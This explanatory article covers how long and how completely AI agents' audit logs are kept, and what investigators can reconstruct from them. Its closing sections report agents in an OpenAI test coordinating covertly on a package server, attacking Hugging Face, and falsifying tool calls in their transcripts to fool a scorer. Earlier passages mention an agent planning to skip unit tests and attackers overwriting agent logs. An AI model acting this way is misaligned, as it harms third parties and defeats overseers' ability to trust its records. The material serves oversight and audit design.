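# Retention and rotation of append-only audit logs for AI systems

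## What is an append-only audit log, and why would anyone delete part of it?

An audit log, or audit trail, is a time-ordered record of what a computer system received, decided and did, which an operator keeps so that other people can check the system's conduct later. Many people use the two names interchangeably, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them separately. Its glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, while an *audit trail* must also be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" around an operation. The second standard is much harder to meet, because a log can list every action with its time and still leave a reader unable to work out why any of them happened.

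AI agents make that test harder to pass. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of an agent as a large language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Such a system may take dozens of steps between a request and a result. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability among ten principles for managing agents, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions "throughout and after execution". Each operator has to decide how long after execution this should remain possible.

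### An invented lender

Suppose a lender lets an AI agent decide 10,000 loan applications a day. The agent writes about 200 KB of log per decision, so the log grows by 2 GB a day, or 730 GB a year. The lender deletes each entry after 180 days, which is close to the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems. On day 0 the agent refuses an applicant, and on day 200 she complains that it must have misread her income. By then the oldest surviving entries date from about day 20, and the lender has deleted the records of about 200,000 decisions, including hers.

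A year of this log fits on one ordinary drive, so disk space alone does not explain why the lender deletes any of it. Each entry contains somebody's income, debts and address, which a thief could exploit and which privacy law may forbid the lender to keep. The lender also has to pay for backups, a search index and people to guard the log, and these costs grow with each day of entries it keeps.

### What an agent's log holds

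A web server typically writes one line per request, recording the time, the visitor's network address, the page, a status code and the number of bytes sent. Each line takes one or two hundred bytes. The record of one decision by the lender's agent takes at least a thousand times as much space.

The difference comes from how an agent works, which Pirch and colleagues describe step by step. The agent's runtime, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a system prompt from standing instructions, stored memory, session history and descriptions of the available tools. It puts this prompt and the user's request into a message list and passes the list to the model. The model returns text, which the runtime appends to the list. If the text contains a tool call, the runtime executes it and appends the result too, and the model then reads the longer list and produces its next step. For the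 loan agent, the list might start with the lending rules and the application, continue with a credit bureau's reply, a retrieved page of policy and an affordability calculation, and end with a refusal.

The message list omits much that an investigator would want. Pirch and colleagues would also have an agent log the messages it turned away, permission checks, newly installed skills (third-party add-ons), uses of credentials, changes to its memory and network requests. Bengio and colleagues also ask developers to record reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A lender would also need a record of any approval by a human employee and of the configuration in force that day, meaning the model version, its settings and the text of the rules.

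All this content is the payload of an entry, as distinct from its metadata (time, sequence number, identifiers) and its hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of the data. The payload accounts for nearly all of the log's size and risk. Pirch and colleagues point out that sensitive data can appear in intermediate messages that no user was meant to see. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Google that logs full of user inputs and tool parameters become targets for attack and need their own protection.

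### Append-only, tamper-evident, tamper-proof

A log is append-only if anyone with write access may add entries at the end but may not change, reorder or silently remove earlier ones. Somebody has to enforce this rule. On Linux, an administrator can set an append-only attribute on a file so that ordinary programs can only add to it, but the administrator can also remove the attribute. In the loan case, the administrator works for the lender, which has the most to lose from an embarrassing entry.

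Tamper-evidence is a different property. A log is tamper-evident if any change to it can be detected, whoever made the change and whatever rights they had. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a design that assumes the machine keeping the log may tamper with it. Clients send events to the machine, and auditors challenge it to prove that particular events are still present and that the current log is consistent with the log they saw earlier. Hash chains and Merkle trees, which link entries through cryptographic hashes, make these proofs possible. In their conference slides, Crosby and Wallach contrast this design with the commercial products of the time, "write only" hardware appliances whose security depended on the appliance operating correctly.

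Their guarantee covers only events logged before the machine was compromised. If that happened on day 50, auditors could still detect changes to the entries from days 0 to 49. Entries from day 50 onwards might have been false when they were written, and tamper-evidence can't reveal that because it only shows whether a record has changed since.

A tamper-proof log is one that nobody can alter, but writers often use the term for something weaker. Bengio and colleagues describe AGENTSAFE, a framework from IBM, as making audit logs tamper-proof because it ties every action to a cryptographically anchored chain of evidence. Such a chain makes a log tamper-evident, which means it can reveal changes but not prevent them. An intruder can still wipe the disk, and the loss can be detected only if someone elsewhere holds an earlier fingerprint of the log to compare against.

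Many current agents don't keep append-only logs. According to Pirch and colleagues, most write to a plain JSON text file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. The team tested four widely used open-source agents in virtual machines, using the recommended default settings where possible, and monitored them from the operating system's kernel to see which attacks succeeded. In one scenario, an attacker who could only send the agent messages tried to gain more than append access to its log files. The attack failed on Nanobot but succeeded within three attempts on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and IronClaw, even though IronClaw's developers had made security its selling point. Four agents are a small sample, and the hosted coding assistants that the study left out run under tighter control.

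### Rotation in ordinary computing

System administrators had to deal with growing logs long before AI. NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) describes the fundamental problem of log management as handling a continuous supply of log data with limited resources. The usual remedy is rotation, in which a program closes the current log file once it reaches a certain age or size and opens a new one.

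The standard tool on Linux is logrotate. In a sample configuration from its manual page, *logrotate(8)*, the tool renames the general system log once a week, so that "messages" becomes "messages.1", last week's "messages.1" becomes "messages.2", and so on. It then signals the logging program to start a new file and compresses the old one. It rotates each file five times before removing it, so an entry survives for five to six weeks, depending on which day of the week the system wrote it.

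For a web server's log, the same sample sets logrotate to start a new file when the current one exceeds 100 KB and, after five rotations, to mail the old file to an address instead of removing it. With a size limit, how long an entry lasts depends on traffic, so a busy week pushes old entries out sooner. The record of a single loan decision, at 200 KB, is twice this limit.

Rotation can also lose entries by accident. Some programs cannot be told to close their log file, so logrotate offers an option called copytruncate, which copies the file and then empties the original. According to the manual, entries written between the two steps may be lost. This hardly matters for a debugging log, but in an audit log it violates the append-only rule by silently removing entries.

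### Archiving, pruning, deletion and holds

Rotation by itself removes nothing. It cuts the log into segments, and the operator then decides what becomes of each one.

| Operation | What the operator does with old entries | What a later investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Closes the segment and starts another | Read and check everything |
| Archiving | Moves closed segments to cheaper, slower storage | Read and check everything, with some delay |
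| Pruning | Deletes the payloads and keeps enough hashes | Check the remaining log, and check an old entry if a copy turns up elsewhere |
| Deletion | Removes payloads and hashes alike | Nothing, as far as those entries go |

NIST's closest term to pruning is log reduction, in which an operator drops unneeded entries and writes the rest to a new, smaller log. A pruned log keeps a fingerprint of each missing payload, whereas a reduced log need not keep any trace of what the operator dropped. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft revision of NIST's older guide, distinguishes clearing a log, which removes all entries before a certain date, from destroying it, which makes the data unrecoverable. By default, logrotate only unlinks an old file, and the administrator has to turn on the option to overwrite it first.

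The retention window is how long an operator keeps an entry before it may delete it. In the weekly example above, the window simply follows from the number of files kept. Scarfone and Souppaya recommend that organisations choose it deliberately for each type of event, along with when entries move from active to cold storage, but they give no figures. NIST asked reviewers of the draft whether the guide should cover retention periods at all, and whether technologies such as generative AI change how organisations should plan their logs. It was still reviewing the comments in March 2026, according to its *Log Management* page.

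A legal hold is an order or duty to suspend scheduled deletion because the records may serve as evidence. When the purpose is to handle an incident or investigation, NIST uses the term "log preservation" for keeping logs that would normally be discarded, because they record activity of particular interest. If the refused applicant had complained on day 150, the lender could have put a hold on her entry, but by day 200 the entry is gone. The hold would have been awkward if the lender deletes by daily segment, because it would have had to either copy out her 200 KB entry or keep the whole day's 2 GB, which includes the finances of 9,999 other people.

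### Who has the log

In practice, several parties hold parts of the lender's log. The lender is the deployer, the party that uses an AI system in its own operations. The company whose model it calls is the provider, which sees the prompts and outputs that pass through its service and may keep them for a while. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after processing them. The provider does not normally see what happened outside the model, such as an employee's approval or the letter sent to the applicant. A third party, such as a log storage company, may hold a copy of whatever the lender sends it.

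Bengio and colleagues divide the work similarly. Developers of agents should build the logging, and deployers should configure it, make it tamper-evident and protect it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them has to keep their trails coherent across organisations. This division covers responsibilities while the system runs, but not whose deletion schedule prevails when the parties choose different ones. If three parties each hold part of a record, it becomes incomplete as soon as one of them deletes its part.

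Who holds the log also affects how far anyone should trust it. A lender that holds the only copy can rewrite it before a dispute. Using an outside holder makes that harder, but it gives another company the applicants' data unless the lender sends only the hashes.

### Three aims in conflict

The lender wants to be able to prove that nobody has altered the record. It also wants to keep the record small and safe from thieves and its own staff, and to be able to work out months later why the agent refused a particular person. Any two of these aims are fairly easy to meet together, at least roughly.

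If the lender had kept everything, on day 200 it could answer the applicant and prove that the answer came from an unaltered log, but it would also be holding 400 GB of financial detail about two million applications. If it had pruned the log, it could show that it logged a decision on day 0 and that the fingerprint had not changed since, but not what income figure the agent had read. It could also have kept a short extract of each decision, such as the amount, the credit score and the outcome. An extract takes little storage, is fairly safe, and might even answer her complaint, but only if someone guessed on day 0 which fields would matter on day 200. It is also weaker evidence than the original, which is why NIST advises leaving original logs unaltered.

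Scarfone and Souppaya warn that recording more is not necessarily better. They add that some organisations generate and store nearly everything for at least a short time in case they need it, which puts security ahead of usability and cost. The invented lender similarly keeps every detail of each decision for 180 days, but the complaint arrived 20 days after that period ended.

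## What has to be kept to reconstruct what an AI system did?

Even if the lender had kept the refused applicant's entry for another month, the entry might not have contained enough to answer her. Some questions about an old log entry are much harder to answer than others. Suppose a company's AI agent books a hotel room at a non-refundable rate, the trip is cancelled, and the finance department wants to know what happened. It may only need to confirm that the agent made the booking. It may want to read the information the agent had at the time, such as the traveller's request and the hotel's cancellation page. It may want to run the same model on the same input to see whether the model makes the same booking. Or it may want to know why the agent chose that rate, which requires changing part of the input and checking whether the choice changes.

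The table shows what an investigator needs for each of these.

| What to keep | Show that it acted | Read back what it saw and did | Run it again | Test why it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, with arguments and time | Yes | Yes | Yes, for comparison | Yes, for comparison |
| Exact prompt and earlier messages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
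| Retrieved text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool results | Yes, to confirm the effect | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus a way to answer new tool calls |
| Model | No | Version name | Working copy of that version | Working copy of that version |
| Sampling settings | No | No | Yes, with the random seed | Yes, though the seed matters less |
| Software and hardware | No | No | Yes, for an exact match | Helpful |
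| Human approvals | Yes, if authority is in dispute | Yes | Only if the model read them | Only if the model read them |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a similar list for people who investigate harm involving agents. It marks two items as useful mainly for re-creating an incident: the system's configuration (random seed, version, temperature) and access to the model itself. Operators can easily forget to keep these because they aren't needed to read a log.

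### Showing that an action took place

Many logs omit details needed to reconstruct what an AI system did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a database, where the log records the call but not the query's arguments or the data that came back. The paper calls such an action covered but not recoverable, and it proposes a separate measure for each property. Action Coverage Rate measures whether the actions that matter appear in the record, and Record Fidelity measures whether each recorded action has enough fields to reconstruct it.

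A complete record of the call can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a command can report failure after it has changed part of its environment. In that case the investigator needs evidence of the effect, such as the hotel's reservation record or a card statement. The paper also warns that a display name such as "coder" may refer to different model versions or sets of permissions, so each log entry has to identify the particular instance that acted.

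### Reading back what the agent saw

An agent's input is often scattered over several files. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, looked for it in OpenClaw, one of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues had attacked. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action, and compared successive images to see which files had changed. The session transcripts were the most informative source. They contain the user's messages, every tool call with its arguments, and every result, with an identifier that links it to its call. But OpenClaw does not store the context window, the complete text that its runtime assembles and sends to the model at each step.

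An investigator can rebuild some of this from other files. The transcript contains edits the agent made to its own memory file with a tool, but not edits the user made to that file in a text editor. In long sessions, OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary, and the transcript marks the places where the agent's context may have changed. A separate report can list the files that went into the system prompt, but Gruber and Hilgert found that it may be missing or cover only the latest state.

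*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research tool that logs the complete context before each model call, the request as sent to the provider, every tool definition and any change to files in the agent's workspace. A researcher can then look up what the model received at each step instead of guessing. The log becomes very repetitive, however, because each context contains most of the previous one. A run of 30 steps stores the opening message 30 times unless the software removes duplicates.

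Operators will have to redact some of this material. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that the record distinguish evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured. Otherwise, a reader who finds a gap can't tell whether to request more access or stop looking.

### The shortest-lived artefact sets the limit

An investigator needs every item in a column of the table at the same time, so the first item to disappear determines how long reconstruction is possible. If an operator keeps prompts for 180 days and tool results for 90, and the model stays available for 60, nobody can properly re-run a decision after day 60.

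OpenClaw keeps its records for very different lengths of time. Transcripts stay on disk, and when a user deletes a session the software only renames the file. The registry of sub-agents keeps entries for 60 minutes by default. Runtime logs, which can list the tools available to the model, become due for deletion after 24 hours, a period fixed in the code. The clean-up routine runs only when the logger starts or its settings change, so an assistant that stays on for weeks may keep these logs longer by accident. A tool call that appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody tampered with the transcript.

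A log that stores only a link can mislead readers if the linked page changes. Suppose the booking agent's log contains only the web address of the hotel's cancellation page, which listed date changes as free when the agent read it. The hotel rewrites the page in the third week. In the fifth week the finance department follows the link, reads terms that the agent never saw, and concludes that the agent ignored them. A dead link would have done less damage, because the department would have known that something was missing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that retrieved documents and tool outputs may be large, sensitive or mutable. Operators may want to store only a link when the content is large or sensitive, but the link is unreliable if the content can change.

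A hash of the page, stored next to the link, would show that the text had changed, but only a copy can restore the old text. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a ledger that stores hashes of each input and output, along with the seed, the model version and a hash of the agent's skills. In an investigation, the parties produce the original content, check it against the hashes and, for agents that have committed to being reproducible, replay the interaction. This keeps private content out of the ledger, but it relies on the parties still having that content when the investigator asks for it.

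### When the model is withdrawn

The model itself may be the first thing to become unavailable to someone who wants to re-run a decision. A company that uses a commercial model can identify it only by name, and *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, notes that the weights and routing behind such models change without notice. TRACE therefore records both the model name it requested and the name the provider reported. Even when the two match, the company is relying on the provider to report accurately which model it ran.

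Providers also retire models openly. According to *Anthropic models*, a third-party directory page, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and has already retired Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, among others. The notice gives customers time to switch, but it does little for investigators, because a deployer that uses a model until its last day in service can't re-run that day's decisions afterward, however long it keeps the log.

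Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number, but it describes preserving the weights as low-cost. Re-running an old decision therefore remains possible in principle, though the commitment does not give customers or outside investigators a right to a re-run.

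On 5 January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company exempted it from the usual shutdown because of its popularity, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports no similar commitment for future models.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers set up secure access programmes so that investigators of severe incidents could use the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident. A deployer that runs an open-weight model can instead keep a copy of the weights with the log, which is easier.

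### Why the same input may give a different output

Even a deployer that has kept everything, including the model, may not get the same output again. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The temperature setting controls how much randomness, and the seed is a number that fixes the random choices. Ordinary servers often produce different text from the same input even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token and the text should be the same every time.

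The underlying reason is that computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Repeatedly multiplying the same two matrices on a graphics processor (GPU) gives identical results down to the last bit, even though its parallel threads may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that this thread timing, which many people blame, mostly doesn't explain why language models' results vary.

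A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch changes the order of addition because the server's kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) divide up their sums differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. When two tokens are nearly tied, the resulting tiny difference in scores can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

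Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The team then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The test used one prompt on one model, so the figure of 80 is a poor guide to other workloads, but the contrast between the two runs is convincing evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the differences.

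The two versions of the birthplace are harmless in an encyclopaedic answer. But in an agent's run, the first token to differ might be in a tool call, which then returns a different result, and the rest of the run diverges. Gruber and Hilgert therefore warn investigators that identical inputs may not leave identical traces.

In principle, an operator could reproduce an old output on ordinary kernels by re-creating everything the server was processing at that moment. To do so, the operator would have to keep other customers' requests too, or at least a detailed record of how the server batched them.

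### What reproducible inference costs

Batch-invariant kernels avoid this problem but run more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab tested their speed on a single GPU running a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Answering 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source inference engine, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

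Other teams have tried to keep the fast kernels. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at normal speed, recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape and rolls back any that don't match before the user sees them. An operator can use this only for the requests that need it, so the overhead grows with their share of the traffic. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels slow down every operation it measured, with matrix multiplication and attention accounting for most of the loss. It instead uses padding and standard kernels whose results don't depend on a request's position in the batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant and deterministic kernels with minimal overhead throughout training and inference, though this is the developer's own account.

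Outputs can change with batch size and with the number of GPUs the model is split across, so both have to stay fixed. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) provides kernels that address the dependence on GPU count. Outputs also vary with GPU type and software version, so the log should record both. An operator has to turn on deterministic inference before the original run, because turning it on during an investigation makes the new runs match each other but not necessarily the original.

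### Checking a stored output against a re-run

Investigators can often do without an exact match, because they usually want to know whether the recorded output could have come from the claimed model. They can test this despite the rounding noise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which a verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded output together into a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in a single pass. Since the model reads the recorded tokens and not its own choices, a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the comparison at later positions.

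The verifier then regenerates the random numbers that the provider used, which is possible if it knows the seed, and works out which token it would have picked. Let ℓ be the model's score for a token, *T* the temperature and *g* the random number for that token. The sampling software picks the token with the highest value of ℓ + *T*·*g*. If the verifier would have picked token *v* and the record contains token *r*, the divergence is

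*d* = (ℓᵥ + *T*·*g*ᵥ) − (ℓᵣ + *T*·*g*ᵣ)

The value *d* is zero when the tokens agree and small when rounding has changed the choice between nearly tied tokens. It is large when the trusted model would have been very unlikely to choose the recorded token. The verifier caps extreme values, averages *d* over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold it set using honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open-weight models, with 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each configuration. When the provider was honest, over 98% of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC) at a false positive rate of 1%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits to save money, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the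 model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The results were worse when the honest runs came from different kinds of hardware. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard check could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 or detect a bug that affected one token in a hundred. It could do both with a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same type of GPU and software as the provider. If the seed is missing, the verifier has to use a cruder statistic, which needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect changes such as compression. Logging the seed and the hardware type therefore greatly reduces the amount of data needed for later checks.

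Unlike tamper-evidence, this method can expose some entries that were false when they were written, because an operator that routinely logged invented model outputs would probably fail a re-run. A single disputed decision is much harder to check, because the tool call that booked the hotel might be only 50 tokens long, and one altered word in a long output might not noticeably change the average. The verifier also assumes that the recorded input is genuine, so a forged tool result would pass if the model had actually responded to it.

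Cryptographic proofs of the computation give stronger guarantees, but they are far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds to commit to one pass through LLaMA-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove it. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to commit to and more than 18 days to prove.

More recent schemes save effort by checking only a sample. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model, stores the scores behind each token choice and produces proofs for randomly selected requests. The scores have their own retention period, after which the provider may delete them if the user hasn't requested an audit. The proof such schemes provide is also limited. *TensorCommitments* (2026) acknowledges that its commitment binds the transcript but doesn't establish that the claimed model produced it. According to *Seal,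 Then Sample* (2026), a committed record can also contain invalid computation outside the part that the auditor checks.

### Testing why the agent acted

A faithful re-run doesn't show which part of the input mattered. An investigator can test this by changing one part and running the model many times with and without the change, because the outputs vary. Suppose the booking agent picks the non-refundable rate in 46 of 50 runs with the original cancellation page, and in 5 of 50 once the investigator removes the sentence about free date changes. That sentence very probably influenced the choice. If the agent picks the rate 46 times either way, the cause may be something else, or two parts of the input may each have been enough on their own. Exact reproducibility matters less here than in a simple re-run, because the investigator is comparing frequencies, but the model version must be the same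 one that made the original choice.

Tools make such experiments harder. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a structured record with a "mock replay" mode, which lets developers try another model or prompt on recorded production data without touching live systems. But the recorded data only includes responses to requests the agent made the first time. If the edited page leads the agent to look up a different hotel, the investigator needs a working copy of the booking site or a convincing substitute. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

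Some causes lie outside the deployer's records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would need to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also search the training data for similar incidents, since training may have reinforced the behaviour. Only the model's developer can supply that material.

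### What reasoning text adds

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and an investigator can learn a lot about motive from it. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. From the actions alone, an investigator might have taken the skipped tests for an oversight. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

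Most deployers get less than this. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the provider returns, which for current flagship models such as Claude and Gemini means summaries and encrypted data instead of the verbatim text. They considered the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive, but a deployer has no original to compare them with. The missing text can also hinder a re-run. If the model reread its earlier reasoning at later steps, that reasoning was part of the input, and the deployer doesn't have it in readable form.

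Even complete reasoning text may misstate the cause of an action. The model generates this text token by token like any other output, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that led to the action. Ezell and colleagues, citing research from 2023, caution that explicit reasoning does not always reflect the reasoning behind a model's final outputs. They also cite a 2025 finding that penalising models during training for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide the behaviour, in which case a log may show less misconduct than occurred.

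Asking the model to explain a decision afterwards gives even weaker evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes this from replaying the decision on its recorded inputs, because the model invents a rationale in retrospect. It also separates observations, such as a tool's response, from interpretations, such as a model's statement about what the response means. By that standard the agent's reasoning is an interpretation, most useful for suggesting what to test. If the booking agent's reasoning mentions free date changes, an investigator can delete the sentence about them from the page and see whether the agent still books the room, provided the deployer kept a copy of the page and the model is still available.

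## How does a retention window limit what can be found out later?

The invented lender keeps each entry for 180 days, and the refused applicant complained on day 200. Whether 180 days is a sensible choice depends on how long people usually take to complain. Let the delay *D* be the number of days between the agent's act and the day somebody asks about it, and let *F*(*W*) be the share of cases in which *D* is at most *W*. If a lender keeps each entry for *W* days, *F*(*W*) is also the share of cases in which it still has the record when somebody asks.

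The model needs some assumption about the delays. Suppose that half of all questions arrive within 60 days, and that the chance of a question arriving tomorrow, if none has arrived yet, is the same every day. The delay then follows an exponential distribution with a median of 60 days:

*F*(*W*) = 1 − 2^(−*W*/60)

Every extra 60 days of retention halves the share of questions that arrive after the record is deleted. The record still exists for about 29% of questions with a 30-day window, 87.5% with 180 days and 98.5% with 365 days. If the lender receives 400 complaints a year, about 50 arrive too late under its 180-day window, and about 6 would under a one-year window.

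Conduct that continues over time needs a longer window. Suppose the loan agent misread overtime pay for 60 days, until a software update happened to fix the fault. An investigator will want to see the first misreadings, because whatever changed just before them probably caused the fault. If the conduct lasted *L* days and someone asks about it *D* days after it ended, the earliest entries are *D* + *L* days old. The whole record survives only if the window *W* is at least that long. This happens in a share *F*(*W* − *L*) of cases, and never if *W* is shorter than *L*. The table shows how often the lender would still have the whole record.

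| Retention window | A single act | Conduct that lasted 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29.3% | 0% |
| 90 days | 64.6% | 29.3% |
| 180 days | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| 365 days | 98.5% | 97.1% |

In many of the remaining cases, the investigator gets only the later part of the record, because a log that deletes by age loses its oldest entries first. The investigator could easily mistake the oldest surviving misreading for the first one and blame it on whatever the lender happened to change that week.

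### How much depends on the assumed delays

The 60-day median and the exponential shape are both invented. The shape makes little difference for short windows but a great deal for long ones. Another distribution with the same median, *F*(*W*) = *W*/(*W* + 60), has a few questions arriving very late. Under it, a 30-day window preserves the record in 33% of cases, slightly more than before, but a 180-day window does so in only 75% and a 365-day window in only 86%. With the 365-day window, about one question in 7 comes too late, compared with one in 68 under the exponential model. To get back to 98.5%, the lender would have to keep its log for almost eleven years.

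Real delays probably have a long tail like this, because people ask for different reasons. An applicant who gets a refusal letter will usually complain within weeks or months, if she complains at all. A regulator comparing approval rates between neighbourhoods, or a lawyer who gradually notices the same complaint from many clients, may take years to ask.

An operator can measure its own delays, but the retention window may bias the result. If the lender's staff find faults only by searching the log, they can't find any that are older than its oldest entry. If the true median delay is 60 days, then under the exponential model with a 30-day window, the faults they find would have a median delay of about 14 days, and the staff might conclude that 30 days was generous. Outside complaints avoid this bias if the lender also counts the ones it could no longer answer.

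### Lost recordings in an air accident

Air accident investigators have long had to work with recorders that overwrite themselves. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shortly after the Boeing 737-9 took off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the cockpit voice recorder in time, and its two-hour loop recorded over the emergency.

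The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had been recommending 25-hour recorders since 2018, and Europe already required them on newly built large airliners. In May 2024 the US Congress passed a law that requires them and gives airlines six years to refit the aircraft they already have. Cutting power to the recorder stops the deletion, as a legal hold does. With a two-hour loop, someone has to remember to do this while still dealing with the emergency, but with a 25-hour loop they have until the next day.

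The investigators could not get a second recording because a different retention window had expired. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug in September 2023 and closed it again without the bolts that hold it in place. The NTSB asked for the factory's security video, but Boeing kept such video for only 30 days and had recorded over it. A window of about four months would have preserved it. The NTSB also asked for the paperwork on the plug's removal, which Boeing could not find. The company's own hypothesis was that nobody had ever filled it in, in which case no retention window could have preserved it.

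### What survived of the attack on Hugging Face

Investigators of AI systems face both kinds of loss, as well as some that don't occur in a cockpit. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how these losses combine. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found that they could leave messages for each other on Artifactory, a server from which they downloaded software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

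In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could establish afterwards as outsiders. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had the transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. They also had a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

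This was enough to reconstruct most of what the agents saw and did, but OpenAI's systems had not captured everything. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Those times matter when hundreds of agents are influencing each other, because an investigator has to know whether an agent read a message before or after it acted. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them. Wijk and colleagues therefore developed a way to estimate them and checked it against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

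Some of the agents' activity was missing from the dataset. To estimate how much, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. The agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but most of their transcripts lacked a little of what they had done. The team concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Part of the loss came from container resets, which returned an agent's virtual computer to an earlier state and removed recent activity from the transcript. An unknown fraction of the transcripts also seemed to have been cut off early.

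The team could estimate the gap only because it had two records of the same events. A reset removed entries from a transcript, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. An operator with a single log has nothing to compare it with. Tamper-evidence doesn't help, because a log can pass every check even if an entry was never written to it.

### Entries that were false from the start

Some of the surviving entries were false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the team had, agents had clearly falsified tool calls, so the transcript did not match what had actually run. All the falsification the team found was small in scale and easy to spot, and came from agents testing whether the technique worked. The team expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some examples it knew about from elsewhere, and it cannot rule out that it also missed subtler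 cases.

The agents did this because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for having found the answer in a forbidden way, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions, but the effect on the record would be the same whatever the motive, and an agent with worse motives could use the same technique.

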